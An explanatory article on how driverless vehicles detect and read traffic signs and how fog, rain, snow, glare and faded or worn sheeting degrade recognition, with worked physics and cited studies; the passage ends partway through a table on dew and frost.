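# Traffic-sign recognition for driverless vehicles in rain, snow, fog and haze, and with faded signs

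## What must a vehicle do to read a traffic sign?

Traffic-sign recognition lets a vehicle find road signs in its camera images and identify each one. It reached production cars around 2008, at first mainly to show the driver the current speed limit. A driverless vehicle needs it for more than reminders, because nobody on board is watching for stop signs the software misses.

Vehicles read traffic signs mainly with cameras. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), attributes this to signs being small, finely detailed and dependent on colour. Radar mostly adds supporting cues, as does LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and the strength of reflections. Anything that degrades the camera image therefore makes signs harder to read. Rain, snow, fog and haze degrade it by scattering light or covering the lens, and a faded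 sign is hard to read even in clear air.

### From camera frame to driving decision

In each camera frame, the vehicle's software must first find the few pixels that belong to a sign and draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around them. This step is sign detection. The next step, sign classification, identifies the sign in the box, for example as a speed limit of 50 km/h or 80 km/h. Together the two steps make up sign recognition, and *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) divides the task in the same way. One network can do both in a single pass, but the distinction is still useful because a system can either miss a sign or find it and misread it.

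A camera delivers many frames each second, so the software must next link the boxes that belong to the same physical sign, a step called tracking. Tracking lets the system discard a box that appears in only one frame, bridge a frame in which the detector missed the sign, and combine several readings. If each frame gives the right reading 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is right about 94% of the time. Voting helps far less in fog or with a faded sign, because every frame is degraded in much the same way and the errors are no longer independent.

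The vehicle must also work out whether the sign applies to it. A speed-limit sign for a slip road can stand a few metres from the motorway lane beside it. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a pipeline that filters out signs facing the other way, signs more than 100 m ahead and signs too far from the drivable area, which the pipeline takes from a map. A further classifier checks whether the sign's content concerns the vehicle's path.

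It is hard to determine which signs are relevant to a vehicle. When Lazar and colleagues counted every sign within 5 m of a lane as relevant, they caught 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs they marked as relevant actually were. Also requiring the sign to lie inside a polygon built from the lanes raised that share to 64% without missing any more relevant signs.

Researchers began linking signs to lanes or roads rather late. *SignEye* (2024) states that earlier methods did not make this link, and proposes a way to assign signs to the vehicle's current lane or road. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a test of whether a model can name the lane that a given sign governs. The survey by Zhao and colleagues still treats linking signs to lanes as future work, because most datasets label signs as isolated objects. The vehicle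 must make this link before it can act on a sign, for example by setting a new target speed or planning to brake.

### How a network learns to find and name signs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies signs takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each type of sign, with the scores adding up to 1. To train it, people collect road images, draw a box around each sign and label its type. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, so nobody writes a rule such as "red ring, white centre, two digits".

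One round of adjustment goes like this. The network receives an image of a 50 sign and gives the label "50" a score of only 0.1. A loss function turns the error into a number. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the score of the correct label, so the loss is 2.3 here and would be 0.1 if the score were 0.9. The algorithm computes, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step of size η against the slope:

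w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The process then repeats for each image in the set, usually over many passes. In a convolutional neural network, the type researchers have used most for signs, many of the weights form small filters that slide across the image. After training, filters near the input typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a ring or a digit. A detector learns in the same way, except that its loss also includes the gap between its box and the box a person drew. It must also learn to give low scores to regions without a sign, which make up nearly the whole image.

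A network trained like this works best on images that resemble its training set. Lazar and colleagues first trained their detector on a dataset from 14 European countries, where its average precision (explained below) was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. On images from more than 60 countries, taken with the same sensor configuration, the score fell to 0.38. Training on those images as well raised it to 0.65. Weather would probably have a similar effect, because a training set with few foggy signs does little to shape the filters to cope with them.

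### A small target that grows quickly

A sign of width W at distance Z spans w = fW/Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Double the distance and the width in pixels halves, while the area falls to a quarter. Lazar and colleagues put a sign at 200 m at as little as 10 by 10 pixels. The rest follows by arithmetic, here for a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

| Distance to sign | Width in pixels | Pixels in total | Time until the vehicle passes it |
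|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 10 | 100 | 6.7 s |
| 100 m | 20 | 400 | 3.3 s |
| 50 m | 40 | 1,600 | 1.7 s |
| 25 m | 80 | 6,400 | 0.8 s |

At 200 m, each digit of a two-digit speed limit is perhaps three pixels wide. Neural networks usually shrink the image in stages, so a ten-pixel sign can end up as a single cell or less. The vehicle could wait until it is closer and has a better view, but halving the distance also halves the time left to act.

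The same geometry complicates tracking. At speed v the sign's width grows at wv/Z pixels per second, which is 1.5 at 200 m and 24 at 50 m. Standard trackers assume that a box moves across the image at a steady rate, so they tend to lose signs. In the Qualcomm tests, two such trackers removed some false boxes but also cut the share of signs found from 73% for the detector alone to 68% and 69%. Tuning one of them, filling in gaps and adding motion models that allow for acceleration raised its share to 74%, one point above the detector alone, with fewer false boxes.

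### Counting the errors

Suppose a road has 100 signs, and a system reports 90 signs, 81 of them correctly. Precision, the share of reported signs that are correct, is 81/90, or 90%. Recall, the share of the signs present that the system reports correctly, is 81/100, or 81%. The miss ratio, the share of the signs present that the system does not find, is 19%, assuming that the nine wrong reports were of things that were not signs. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is about 85% here. It is closer to the lower of the two values, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall.

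If some of the nine wrong reports were misread signs, a count of detections alone would treat those signs as found. A count of full recognition would count each one as two errors, a wrong report and a sign that the system failed to report correctly.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and all these figures depend on the threshold chosen for reporting a sign. Average precision (AP) allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. To compute it, one ranks the boxes from most to least confident, works out the precision at each level of recall, and averages those precisions. The mean AP over sign classes is called mAP.

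AP also depends on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A lenient version of AP accepts a value of 0.5, while the stricter version that Lazar and colleagues use averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The stricter version lowers scores more for small signs, because a small error in position matters more for a small box. Shifting a ten-pixel box sideways by two pixels reduces the value from 1 to 0.67, whereas the same shift leaves an 80-pixel box at 0.95. Their detector scored 0.51 on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.90 on those larger than 96 by 96, and some of that gap probably comes from loose boxes rather than missed signs.

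What is counted matters just as much. The 74% recall above means 26% of signs were missed, yet the same paper reports a miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences, and it defines miss ratio as one minus recall. The tracking test used deliberately difficult scenes, which explains part of the difference. For the 0.49% figure, Lazar and colleagues also seem to count a sign as found if the system detects it at some point during the approach, though they do not say so explicitly.

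### Why equal errors are not equal dangers

A vehicle that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at full speed, and its sign reader's output won't show that a sign was missed. When a vehicle misreads a speed limit, the harm depends on the error. Reading 20 as 70 can lead to dangerous speeding, while reading 100 as 80 mostly makes the trip slower. A phantom sign, which is a report of a sign that is not there, can make a vehicle brake for no visible reason in front of the traffic behind it. Raising the confidence threshold removes phantom signs but causes more real signs to be missed, so no single setting is best against every danger.

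Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tried to measure the danger of misreading signs. They rated each possible confusion 0 for harmless, 1 for minor or 2 for a possible serious accident, with penalties of 0, 1 and 10 points. They calculated a risk score by multiplying each penalty by how often the confusion occurred and adding the results. They then combined three networks by weighted voting and tested them on 6,315 images of German signs. One set of weights came from the networks' own risk scores and another from the language model GPT-4o. The GPT-4o weights gave slightly higher accuracy, 98.50% against 98.40%, but also more errors at level 2 (13 against 11) and level 1 (42 against 24). A difference of two serious errors is too small to rank the methods, but the results do show that a system can be more accurate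 overall and still make more of the dangerous errors.

The severity levels are judgements, and some of them look wrong for a driverless car. Gao and colleagues rate a stop sign misread as a general danger warning at level 0, although a vehicle that acted on that reading would not stop. Their score also leaves out missed signs and detections of signs that aren't there.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

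A driver-assistance system shows the signs it reads to a human driver. Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* describes the usual arrangement, in which a camera behind the windscreen scans the road and the dashboard displays the sign. Carmakers tell drivers not to rely entirely on these systems. Mazda's list of conditions in which its system can fail includes heavy rain, snow, glare, tunnel entrances and heavy luggage that tilts the nose of the car upwards.

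European law builds on the same division of labour. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the tests for intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or holds the car back. A recital to the regulation, in the copy kept by the legal database Lexaris, states that such systems need "only provide assistance to drivers" and not self-driving capability. The driver can switch the system off. The system has up to two seconds after the car passes a sign to determine the limit, by which time a car travelling at 30 m/s is 60 m past the sign. That delay is tolerable for a speed display but would make the system useless for stop signs. The regulation also counts a sign as applicable if it applies to at least one lane of the carriageway, so the system largely avoids the hard problem of working out which lane a sign applies to. The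 requirement is certain to apply only where the signs show no significant damage, such as fading.

A driverless vehicle has to notice its own errors because no person is there to correct them, though it may have a map as a second source of information and often has additional sensors. Much of the evidence on reading signs in bad weather comes from research detectors scored on stored images and from driver assistance in ordinary cars. Neither kind of result applies directly to a driverless vehicle, because detector scores usually do not cover lanes or braking, and road tests of driver assistance measure products whose makers expect a driver to catch mistakes.

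### From colour rules to neural networks

The earliest systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. A program might pick out pixels within a certain range of red, check whether their edges formed a circle or triangle, and pass the result to a simple classifier. Standard sign designs, many of which date back to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, made this easier. But these methods coped poorly with changes in light, viewpoint and background, according to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind the survey. A fixed range of red, for instance, can fail at dusk or on a sign that has faded to pink. The first production systems kept the problem manageable by reading only round speed-limit signs and, on the Opel Insignia, overtaking restrictions.

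Convolutional networks replaced the handmade cues as labelled collections grew. A Swedish dataset from 2011 had 5,582 examples of 20 types of sign. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which became a standard test, has 51,839 examples of 43 types. The TS-1M collection, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2026, has more than a million images of 454 types, some of them altered copies. Later datasets also moved from cropped signs to whole street scenes, so a system must first find the sign. Researchers adopted general-purpose detectors for that step, notably the YOLO family, which finds and labels objects in one pass. Some recent work uses vision-language models, which relate images to written descriptions. One of these, CLIP, did well in the TS-1M tests on rare signs and on signs from regions left out of its training.

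The best single network that Gao and colleagues tested classified 98% of the GTSRB images correctly. Those images are cropped pictures of signs from one country, and Zhao and colleagues warn that high accuracy on such benchmarks may not carry over to real driving.

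## How do rain, snow, fog and haze spoil the image of a sign?

Light from a traffic sign crosses tens of metres of air and a pane of glass before it reaches the camera, and weather can interfere in both places. (Snow, dew or frost on the sign face is a different problem, because it changes the light before it leaves the sign.) The effect depends largely on particle size. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, give the size of fog droplets as 1 to 10 micrometres, which is too small for a camera to detect them individually, so each pixel records the combined effect of many droplets. Raindrops, at 1 to 10 millimetres, are visible individually.

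### Fog removes light and adds light

A thin layer of fog, of thickness dx, scatters a fraction β dx of the sign's light out of its path. Here β is the scattering coefficient, in units of "per metre", and thicker fog has a larger β. Each further layer removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the light falls off exponentially with distance. The fraction that survives a distance d is the transmission:

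t = exp(−βd)

Droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera. Let A be the brightness of this airlight at full strength, as one would see it looking into an endless depth of fog. A layer at distance x contributes Aβ dx, and only a fraction exp(−βx) of that gets through the fog in front of it. Adding up the layers between the camera and the sign gives

∫₀ᵈ Aβ exp(−βx) dx = A·(1 − exp(−βd)) = A·(1 − t)

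If J is the brightness a pixel would have in the clear image, its brightness in the observed image, I, is the sum of the two parts:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

*DehazeNeRF* (2023) derives the same formula from a more general equation by assuming that the droplets give off no light and absorb very little, that light scatters only once on its way to the camera, and that both the fog and the daylight are uniform. Real fog is patchy, and in dense fog light scatters many times, which blurs outlines in a way the formula leaves out. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, acknowledge that uniformity is a strong assumption but argue that the resulting images are good substitutes for real fog. Researchers still use the formula to add fog to clear pictures, for instance in *FogDrive* (2026) and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*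 (2026), so experiments on simulated fog rely on the same simplifications.

The formula also covers haze, in which the particles are mostly dry dirt rather than water droplets.

### From optical range to grey levels

Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range, V, rather than by β. V is the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength, and it can be measured with a transmissometer. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or β ≈ 3/V. By definition, fog has an optical range below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre. The "light", "moderate" and "dense" fogs in *FogDrive* have ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 m, so even the "light" fog is much denser than the definition requires.

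In fog with an optical range of 200 m, β is 0.015 per metre. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a sign's white face might measure 180 in clear air and its black digits 30, while the airlight might measure 200.

| Distance | Transmission | White face | Black digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| 50 m | 0.47 | 191 | 120 | 71 |
| 100 m | 0.22 | 196 | 162 | 34 |
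| 200 m | 0.05 | 199 | 192 | 7.5 |

The airlight is the same for the face and the digits, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which is 150·t. The digits turn from black to pale grey, while the face hardly changes. Colours also become paler. A red ring with red, green and blue values of 180, 30 and 30 becomes 196, 162 and 162 at 100 m, which is a pale pink. The arithmetic assumes that pixel values are proportional to light, as *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) also does, but many cameras adjust the values before software receives them.

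Fog like this reduces the contrast between details in the image but leaves them in the same place. Reversing the formula could in principle restore the difference to 150, but it would also amplify the camera's random noise. Noise of two grey levels is trivial when the difference is 150 but serious when fog has cut it to 7.5.

Thin haze does much less harm at the distances where vehicles read signs. With an optical range of 2 km, the transmission at 100 m is 0.86, which leaves 129 of the 150 levels.

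### Why the first reliable reading comes late

A distant sign is harder to read because it is both faint and small. If the noise in each pixel is independent, the sign's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to its contrast times the square root of the number of pixels it covers. That square root is proportional to the sign's width in the image, so contrast times width is a rough measure of how readable the sign is.

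Suppose that a system in clear air first reads a sign reliably at 100 m, where the sign is 20 pixels wide and the difference is the full 150 levels. In fog, the same product of contrast and width occurs at the distance Z that satisfies Z = 100·exp(−3Z/V), with both distances in metres. For a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, this gives:

| Optical range | First reliable reading | Time until the vehicle passes the sign |
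|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100 m | 3.3 s |
| 400 m | 63 m | 2.1 s |
| 200 m | 48 m | 1.6 s |
| 100 m | 35 m | 1.2 s |
| 50 m | 24 m | 0.8 s |

In the table, even an optical range of 200 m halves the distance at which the system can read a sign, from 100 m to 50 m. These figures are illustrative, not measured. A trained network will not follow the rule exactly, and a well-designed vehicle would slow down in fog, which would give it more time to read the sign.

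Researchers could test how fog affects sign detection with FROSI (Foggy Road Sign Images), a set of 504 synthetic road scenes built by Gruyer, Halmaoui and colleagues. Signs in the scenes are up to 300 m away and measure between 16 by 16 and 200 by 200 pixels. Each scene appears in seven densities of fog, with visibility from 50 to 400 m. In *Road Sign-Aided Estimation of Visibility Conditions*, Belaroussi and Gruyer compared the signs a camera detected with those recorded in a digital map, and estimated the visibility from how their detector behaves in fog.

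Distance also makes small lettering harder to read, even without fog. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, photographed signs in Virginia and North Carolina from about 60, 120 and 150 m. By day, characters were easy to read at all three distances, though small ones became less legible further away. The team encountered little bad weather, so their results don't show how much fog further reduces legibility.

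In fog, the most likely error is that the system misses a sign or detects it too late. It becomes more likely to misclassify a speed-limit sign at distances where the ring is visible but the digits are not, because a 50 and an 80 then look much alike. At 100 m, each digit is only about six pixels wide.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) reports a simulation experiment in which severe conditions reduced recall by 68% and precision by 29% on average. But these conditions included blur, darkness and other faults as well as weather. The paper grades severity by the effect on small, distant signs, from no visible effect at level 1 to signs that are nearly impossible to see at level 5.

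### Fog at night

The formula treats the airlight as constant across the image, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally valid only by day. At night the scattered light comes from headlights and street lamps, and its brightness varies from one part of the image to another.

At night, an unlit sign must rely on the vehicle's headlights, so the light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the sign and on the way back. The surviving fraction is t² instead of t. In fog with an optical range of 200 m, that is 0.22 at 50 m and 0.05 at 100 m. A sign 100 m away at night therefore loses the same fraction of its light to the fog as one 200 m away by day. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because some scattered light still travels roughly forwards and reaches the sign.

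*AutoWeather4D* (2026), which changes the weather in driving videos, adds up the scattered light from every lamp and assumes that fog scatters light mostly forwards. With its formula and setting, scattering straight ahead is about 730 times as strong as scattering straight back. Fog can therefore create a wide, bright halo around oncoming headlights. A much smaller share of the light from a vehicle's own headlights scatters back, but it comes from droplets directly in front of the camera, where the beam is strongest and the returning light passes through little fog.

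This veil weakens the sign's contrast, and where a halo drives pixels to their maximum value, the information in them is lost. In both cases, the system is more likely to miss the sign than to misread it. The problem also matters when choosing a headlight beam. *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* lists adjusting vehicle lights automatically as one use for a camera that can measure fog at night.

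### Rain in the air

A falling drop acts as a wide-angle lens. Garg and Nayar calculated that it collects light from a field of view of about 165°, so a drop in front of a black digit mostly shows the sky and surroundings. To check this, they filmed drops falling 3 m in front of a board striped in six shades of grey, under an overcast sky. Each drop brightened its patch of the image by a similar amount, whichever stripe was behind it.

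A raindrop moves while the shutter is open and leaves a streak in the image. A drop 2 mm across falls at roughly 6 m/s, so it travels about 6 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. If it is 5 m from the camera, its streak looks as long as a 1.2 m line on a sign 100 m away. The streak can therefore cross the whole sign, though it is only about one pixel wide.

A rain streak blocks very little of the sign's light, and the light it adds matters more. According to *Single Image Deraining* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a drop covers any one pixel for less than 3.9% of the exposure, so it would take at most 6 levels off a brightness difference of 150 between the digits and the sign's white face. If the sky is four times as bright as the white face, a streak can add up to 28 levels along its path. On a sign that fog or distant rain has already faded to a difference of 34 levels, that streak stands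 out nearly as much as the digits.

Streaks add false detail that could well make a recognition system misclassify a sign in a single frame. For example, they could break up the left side of an 8 so that it looks like a 3. But streaks fall in different places in each frame, so combining readings from several frames should remove many of these errors.

The camera's settings also affect how visible rain is. In measurements by Columbia University, with exposures from 8 to 125 milliseconds, the visibility of rain was inversely proportional to the square root of the exposure time. The longest exposure would make rain about a quarter as visible as the shortest, but a moving vehicle can hardly use it because of motion blur. At 30 m/s, a sign 0.7 m wide, 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side would smear across about 17 pixels in 125 milliseconds, and the sign itself is only 40 pixels wide. Kassing and colleagues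 had trouble with motion blur at night on dry roads. In the Columbia measurements, rain was also most visible when the camera focused near its hyperfocal distance, the setting that keeps the greatest depth of the scene sharp. Fixed-focus vehicle cameras often use a setting close to this.

Yang and colleagues explain that distant rain streaks merge with other water in the air into a veil that lowers contrast much as fog does. Heavy rain therefore both lowers the sign's contrast and covers it with streaks, and the lower contrast makes a missed sign more likely. Yang and colleagues warn that the formulas researchers use to simulate rain are only loosely based on physics, and that nobody has verified them in theory or by experiment.

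### Drops on the windscreen

A drop on the glass bends light from the whole scene, including any sign, into a small patch of the image. *Adherent Raindrop Modeling, Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2015) reports that a sharply focused drop shrinks the scene by a measured factor of about 20 to 30. A sign 40 pixels wide would be one or two pixels wide inside the drop, too small to read. It would also be upside down, as *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) notes.

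Vehicle cameras focus on the road, so the drops are out of focus and mix with what is behind them. You and colleagues describe a pixel in such an area as

I = (1 − α)·Iₑ + α·Iᵣ

where Iₑ is the light from the scene behind the drop, Iᵣ the light that arrives through the drop, and α the share of the pixel's light path that the drop covers. This has the same form as the fog formula, with 1 − α in place of the transmission. A blurred drop behaves rather like a small patch of fog stuck to the glass.

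The effect of a raindrop on the windscreen depends on its size. The beam of light that reaches the camera from a distant sign is about as wide as the lens aperture where it crosses the windscreen. If the aperture is 3 mm wide, a 1 mm drop can block at most a ninth of the light, and the sign keeps most of its contrast. Drops that cling to glass can be up to 5 mm wide, according to You et al., and a drop of that size blocks all of the light from a sign behind its centre.

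Such a drop 5 cm from the lens would completely block an area about 115 pixels across for a camera that shows a 0.7 m sign as 20 pixels at 100 m. A sign 4 m to the side moves about that far across the image as the vehicle closes from 100 m to 50 m, so one badly placed drop could hide it for well over a second at 30 m/s. Extra frames help little because the drop barely moves. On a car travelling at 30 km/h, You et al. saw drops move by no more than 0.01 pixels per second. Wipers can clear a windscreen, but a roof-mounted camera may not have any.

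The most likely effect of an unfocused raindrop is a missed sign. *M2GAN* (2021) describes objects seen through such drops as enlarged, rounded and badly blurred, which leaves a detector little to recognise. The drop's soft edge is also usually wider than the sign, so it tends to dim both digits of a speed limit rather than hide only one.

Raindrops are difficult to simulate well. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) traces light through 50 to 70 artificial drops per image and then blurs them with a uniform disc. You et al. had already criticised that kind of blur as inaccurate, because a real drop looks different from slightly different angles.

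### Spray, snow and glare

Road spray combines several of these effects. Tyres throw up a cloud of fine droplets, which acts like a short stretch of very thick fog, and larger drops, often dirty, which land on the windscreen. If the optical range inside the cloud is 20 m, 10 m of spray has a transmission of 0.22, the same as 100 m of fog with a range of 200 m. Spray from a lorry can weaken or hide the image of a sign for as long as the driverless vehicle follows the lorry, so the sign reader will probably miss the sign rather than misread it.

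Snowflakes are larger than most raindrops and fall more slowly, at around 1 m/s. A flake 1 cm across and 5 m from the camera can cover a pixel for more than half of a 10-millisecond exposure, even when the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s. On a sign 100 m away, it largely hides a patch 20 cm across, roughly the size of one digit, so the recogniser could well misclassify the sign. The flake will usually have moved off the sign by the next frame, so voting over frames helps, as it does with rain streaks.

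Dense snowfall also creates a haze over the scene which, like fog, mostly causes signs to be missed. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (Galshetwar, Hambarde and colleagues, 2025) describes a snow simulation that adds a layer of flakes to a hazy image. By day, the simulated flakes are strongest over dark parts of the scene, so they would affect black digits most. At night, they are strongest over bright parts.

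Glare from a wet road usually harms the image of a sign indirectly, because the reflection appears below the sign. The wet surface reflects a low sun or oncoming headlights into the camera, where some of the light scatters inside the lens, or in drops on the windscreen, and lowers contrast across the rest of the picture. The camera may also shorten its exposure in response. Halving the exposure would cut a difference of 150 grey levels between the sign's face and its digits to 75, which is closer to the noise level. If the glare falls on the sign itself, the face and the digits can both reach 255. No later processing can then separate them, and the system is far more likely to miss the sign than to misclassify it.

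## What happens when the sign itself fades, wears or is covered?

By day, a traffic sign scatters sunlight in every direction, and its pigments determine the colours a camera records. At night, only the vehicle's headlights illuminate a sign that has no lighting of its own. Ordinary white paint would scatter that light in every direction, and very little would reach a camera 100 m away. Sign makers therefore cover the face with retroreflective sheeting, a film that sends headlight light back towards its source. Wear can damage the pigments, the film's optics or both, while dew, frost or snow can dim even a new sign.

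### How sheeting sends light back

Sheeting contains either tiny glass beads or tiny prisms. A bead works as a lens with a mirror behind it. A bead of radius R and refractive index n (a measure of how strongly it bends light) focuses parallel light at a distance nR/(2(n − 1)) from its centre. When n is 2, the focus falls on the back of the bead, and light reflected there leaves the bead parallel to its original path.

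A microprism is the corner of a tiny cube, with three faces at right angles. Each face reverses one component of a ray's direction, so a ray travelling in the direction (a, b, c) leaves in the direction (−a, −b, −c), back the way it came.

Bischoff and Bullock's *Sign Retroreflectivity Study* (2002) describes the common grades of retroreflective sheeting. Engineering-grade sheeting (Type I) has beads embedded in clear plastic. High-intensity sheeting (Type III) has a layer of air in front of the beads, which makes them bend light more strongly, and it returns three to four times as much light as Type I. Prismatic sheeting can be brighter still.

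The coefficient of retroreflection, R_A, is the brightness of the sign divided by the amount of light falling on it, in candelas per lux per square metre. All the retroreflectivity figures below use this unit. If headlights send I candelas towards a sign at distance d, the sign's brightness is

L = R_A · I/d²

If headlights direct 1,000 candelas at a sign 100 m away, a white face with a coefficient of retroreflection (R_A) of 250 has a brightness of 25 candelas per square metre, and one with an R_A of 50 has a brightness of 5. A perfectly white matt surface has an R_A of 1/π, or about 0.3, so even poor sheeting is far brighter than paint. LiDAR also benefits from retroreflective sheeting, because it too lights the sign from the vehicle.

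The returned light forms a narrow cone around the headlights, and R_A drops quickly away from its centre. One standard measurement uses an angle of 0.2° between the incoming and returning light, which is the angle for a driver about 150 m from the sign whose eyes are about half a metre above the headlights. At 100 m the driver's angle is 0.3°, but the angle for a roof camera 1 m above the headlights is nearly 0.6°, so the sign probably appears dimmer to the camera than to the driver.

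### Fading by day and dimming by night

The US Federal Highway Administration attributes much of the loss of retroreflectivity to ultraviolet light, moisture and pollutants. Ultraviolet light breaks down pigments and can make the sign's plastic film cloudy or brittle. Dirt absorbs light as the light enters the film and again as it leaves. Vandals add to the damage with spray paint, paintballs and gunshots.

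Water can stop some prisms working. Many prisms have no metal coating and reflect light only because there is air behind them. In a common plastic with a refractive index of 1.59, light reflects completely if it strikes the back face at more than 39° from the perpendicular. A ray entering a cube corner head-on strikes at 55°, above that limit. If water seeps in behind the prism, the limit rises to 57° and much of the light escapes through the back.

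In daylight, fading shows mostly as a loss of colour. The red of a stop sign is often a transparent ink over white sheeting, so light passes through the ink twice. Suppose fresh ink lets through 41% of green and blue light on each pass, so that about 17% remains after both. If the white letters measure 180 in each channel of the camera image, the red background measures 180 in red, 30 in green and 30 in blue. If fading lets 70% of green and blue light through on each pass, the background becomes 180, 88 and 88, a dull pink. The difference between letters and background in the green channel falls from 150 levels to 92.

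The black digits on a speed-limit sign tend to outlast its red ring, because black pigments usually fade much less than red ones. In daylight, fading is therefore more likely to make a detector miss the ring than to make a classifier confuse 50 with 80. Image processing can strengthen the remaining colour, but it cannot distinguish a faded red ring from one that was always pink.

Loss of retroreflectivity is a separate fault from fading. A sign whose beads have clouded over or fallen out can look bright red and white at noon and almost black in headlights. If the ink has faded but the sheeting is sound, the sign can look washed out by day and still shine at night, though its red areas then return too much light and its white letters stand out less. FHWA warns that inspectors cannot easily judge a sign's night-time visibility in daylight.

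Wear can also be patchy. On yellow no-passing signs more than 15 years old, Bischoff and Bullock found "dead spots", areas that had stopped returning light and looked black at night. A dead spot on a speed-limit sign could merge with a black digit and change the digit's apparent shape. Voting over several frames would not correct the error, because the spot is in the same place on the sign in every frame.

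### US minimum levels

FHWA (2007) issued a rule setting minimum levels of retroreflectivity for signs in use. *Traffic Sign Retroreflectivity and the Canadian Environment* (Hildebrand and Bergin, 2004) lists the levels proposed in 2002. The adopted rule kept those levels for the signs below, but it also restricts where agencies may use the dimmer grades.

| Sign | Minimum R_A |
|---|---|
| Black on white, such as a US speed limit | White 50 |
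| White on red, such as a stop sign | White 35, red 7, and white at least three times red |
| Black on yellow, large or with a bold symbol | Yellow 50 |
| Black on yellow, smaller or with fine detail | Yellow 75 |
| White on green, beside the road | White 120, green 15 |
| White on green, overhead | White 250, green 25 |

FHWA based these levels on what human drivers need, and a camera may need more or less light than a driver. Some signs may also fall below these levels. According to FHWA's *Sign Retroreflectivity*, the June 2014 compliance date applies only to having and using a method designed to keep signs above the minimum. Before the rule, studies cited by Bischoff and Bullock estimated that 5% to 5.5% of state-controlled signs would need replacing. The share was significantly higher for local authorities, many of which had no replacement programme.

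### Why ten years for red signs?

Indiana replaced its highway signs every ten years, and Bischoff and Bullock investigated whether that was the right interval. They analysed 1,341 signs in service, all made with 3M's high-intensity sheeting, taking three readings of each colour with a handheld instrument. They then fitted a straight line to the readings for each background colour:

| Background | Signs | Fitted R_A when new | Fitted R_A at 10 years | Variation explained by age |
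|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 415 | 52 | 32 | 32% |
| White | 683 | 254 | 245 | 2% |
| Yellow | 243 | 222 | 187 | 19% |

They concluded that white and yellow signs could stay up for at least 12 years, but that red signs should come down after ten because their colour has faded too much by then. The night-time readings don't really support that limit. Only four of the 415 red signs, about 1%, averaged below the proposed minimum, and the fitted line would not reach 7 until about 22 years. The limit depends mainly on the red getting too pale, which R_A does not measure directly.

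The red areas of the Indiana signs got dimmer at night with age, and the ratio of white to red rose from about 4 when new to about 9 at ten years. On one sign the white measured 255 and the red 3, so it would look white on black in headlights. These readings also conflict with the usual account of fading, in which red ink becomes more transparent, because that would let more light through and make the red areas brighter. Ink that turns cloudy or dark would explain the readings better, but the study did not test this.

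Bischoff and Bullock's finding on sunlight is also doubtful, because their averages conflict with their test values. They reported no significant difference between red signs facing south and those facing other ways. Among signs aged 10 to 15 years, however, they give an average of 20 for those facing south, against 30 for north, 34 for east and 39 for west. A standard t-test on their printed averages, variances and sample sizes gives values of about 4 to 5, where 2 is normally enough for significance, but they print values of 0.3 or less. Either the averages or the test values must be wrong, and if the averages are right, sunlight matters a good deal for old red signs. Three of the four red signs below the minimum also faced roughly south.

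Wiping signs with a dry mop to remove dirt barely changed their readings, even in the industrial area around Gary, where readings for white backgrounds rose only from 258 to 262. In earlier studies, washing signs produced larger gains, of 8% to 24% for high-intensity sheeting.

The results may understate how much signs deteriorate with age. Crews tend to replace faded red signs early because the fading is easy to see, so the old red signs still standing are probably the ones that lasted best. The fitted lines also cover only one maker's high-intensity sheeting, so they don't show how fast engineering-grade or prismatic signs wear.

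### Dew, frost and snow on the face

Sheeting has to return light to within a fraction of a degree of the direction it came from, so even a thin layer of water drops or ice crystals can scatter much of it. Hildebrand and Bergin measured the effect in Fredericton, Canada, over five months in the autumn and winter of 2003–04. They mounted 12 samples of new sheeting outdoors, facing north, and checked them almost every morning and night. When dew or frost had formed, they measured six fixed points on each sample. They recorded dew 13 times and frost 21 times.

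| Sheeting | Dry | Dew | Frost, all cases | Frost, over 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
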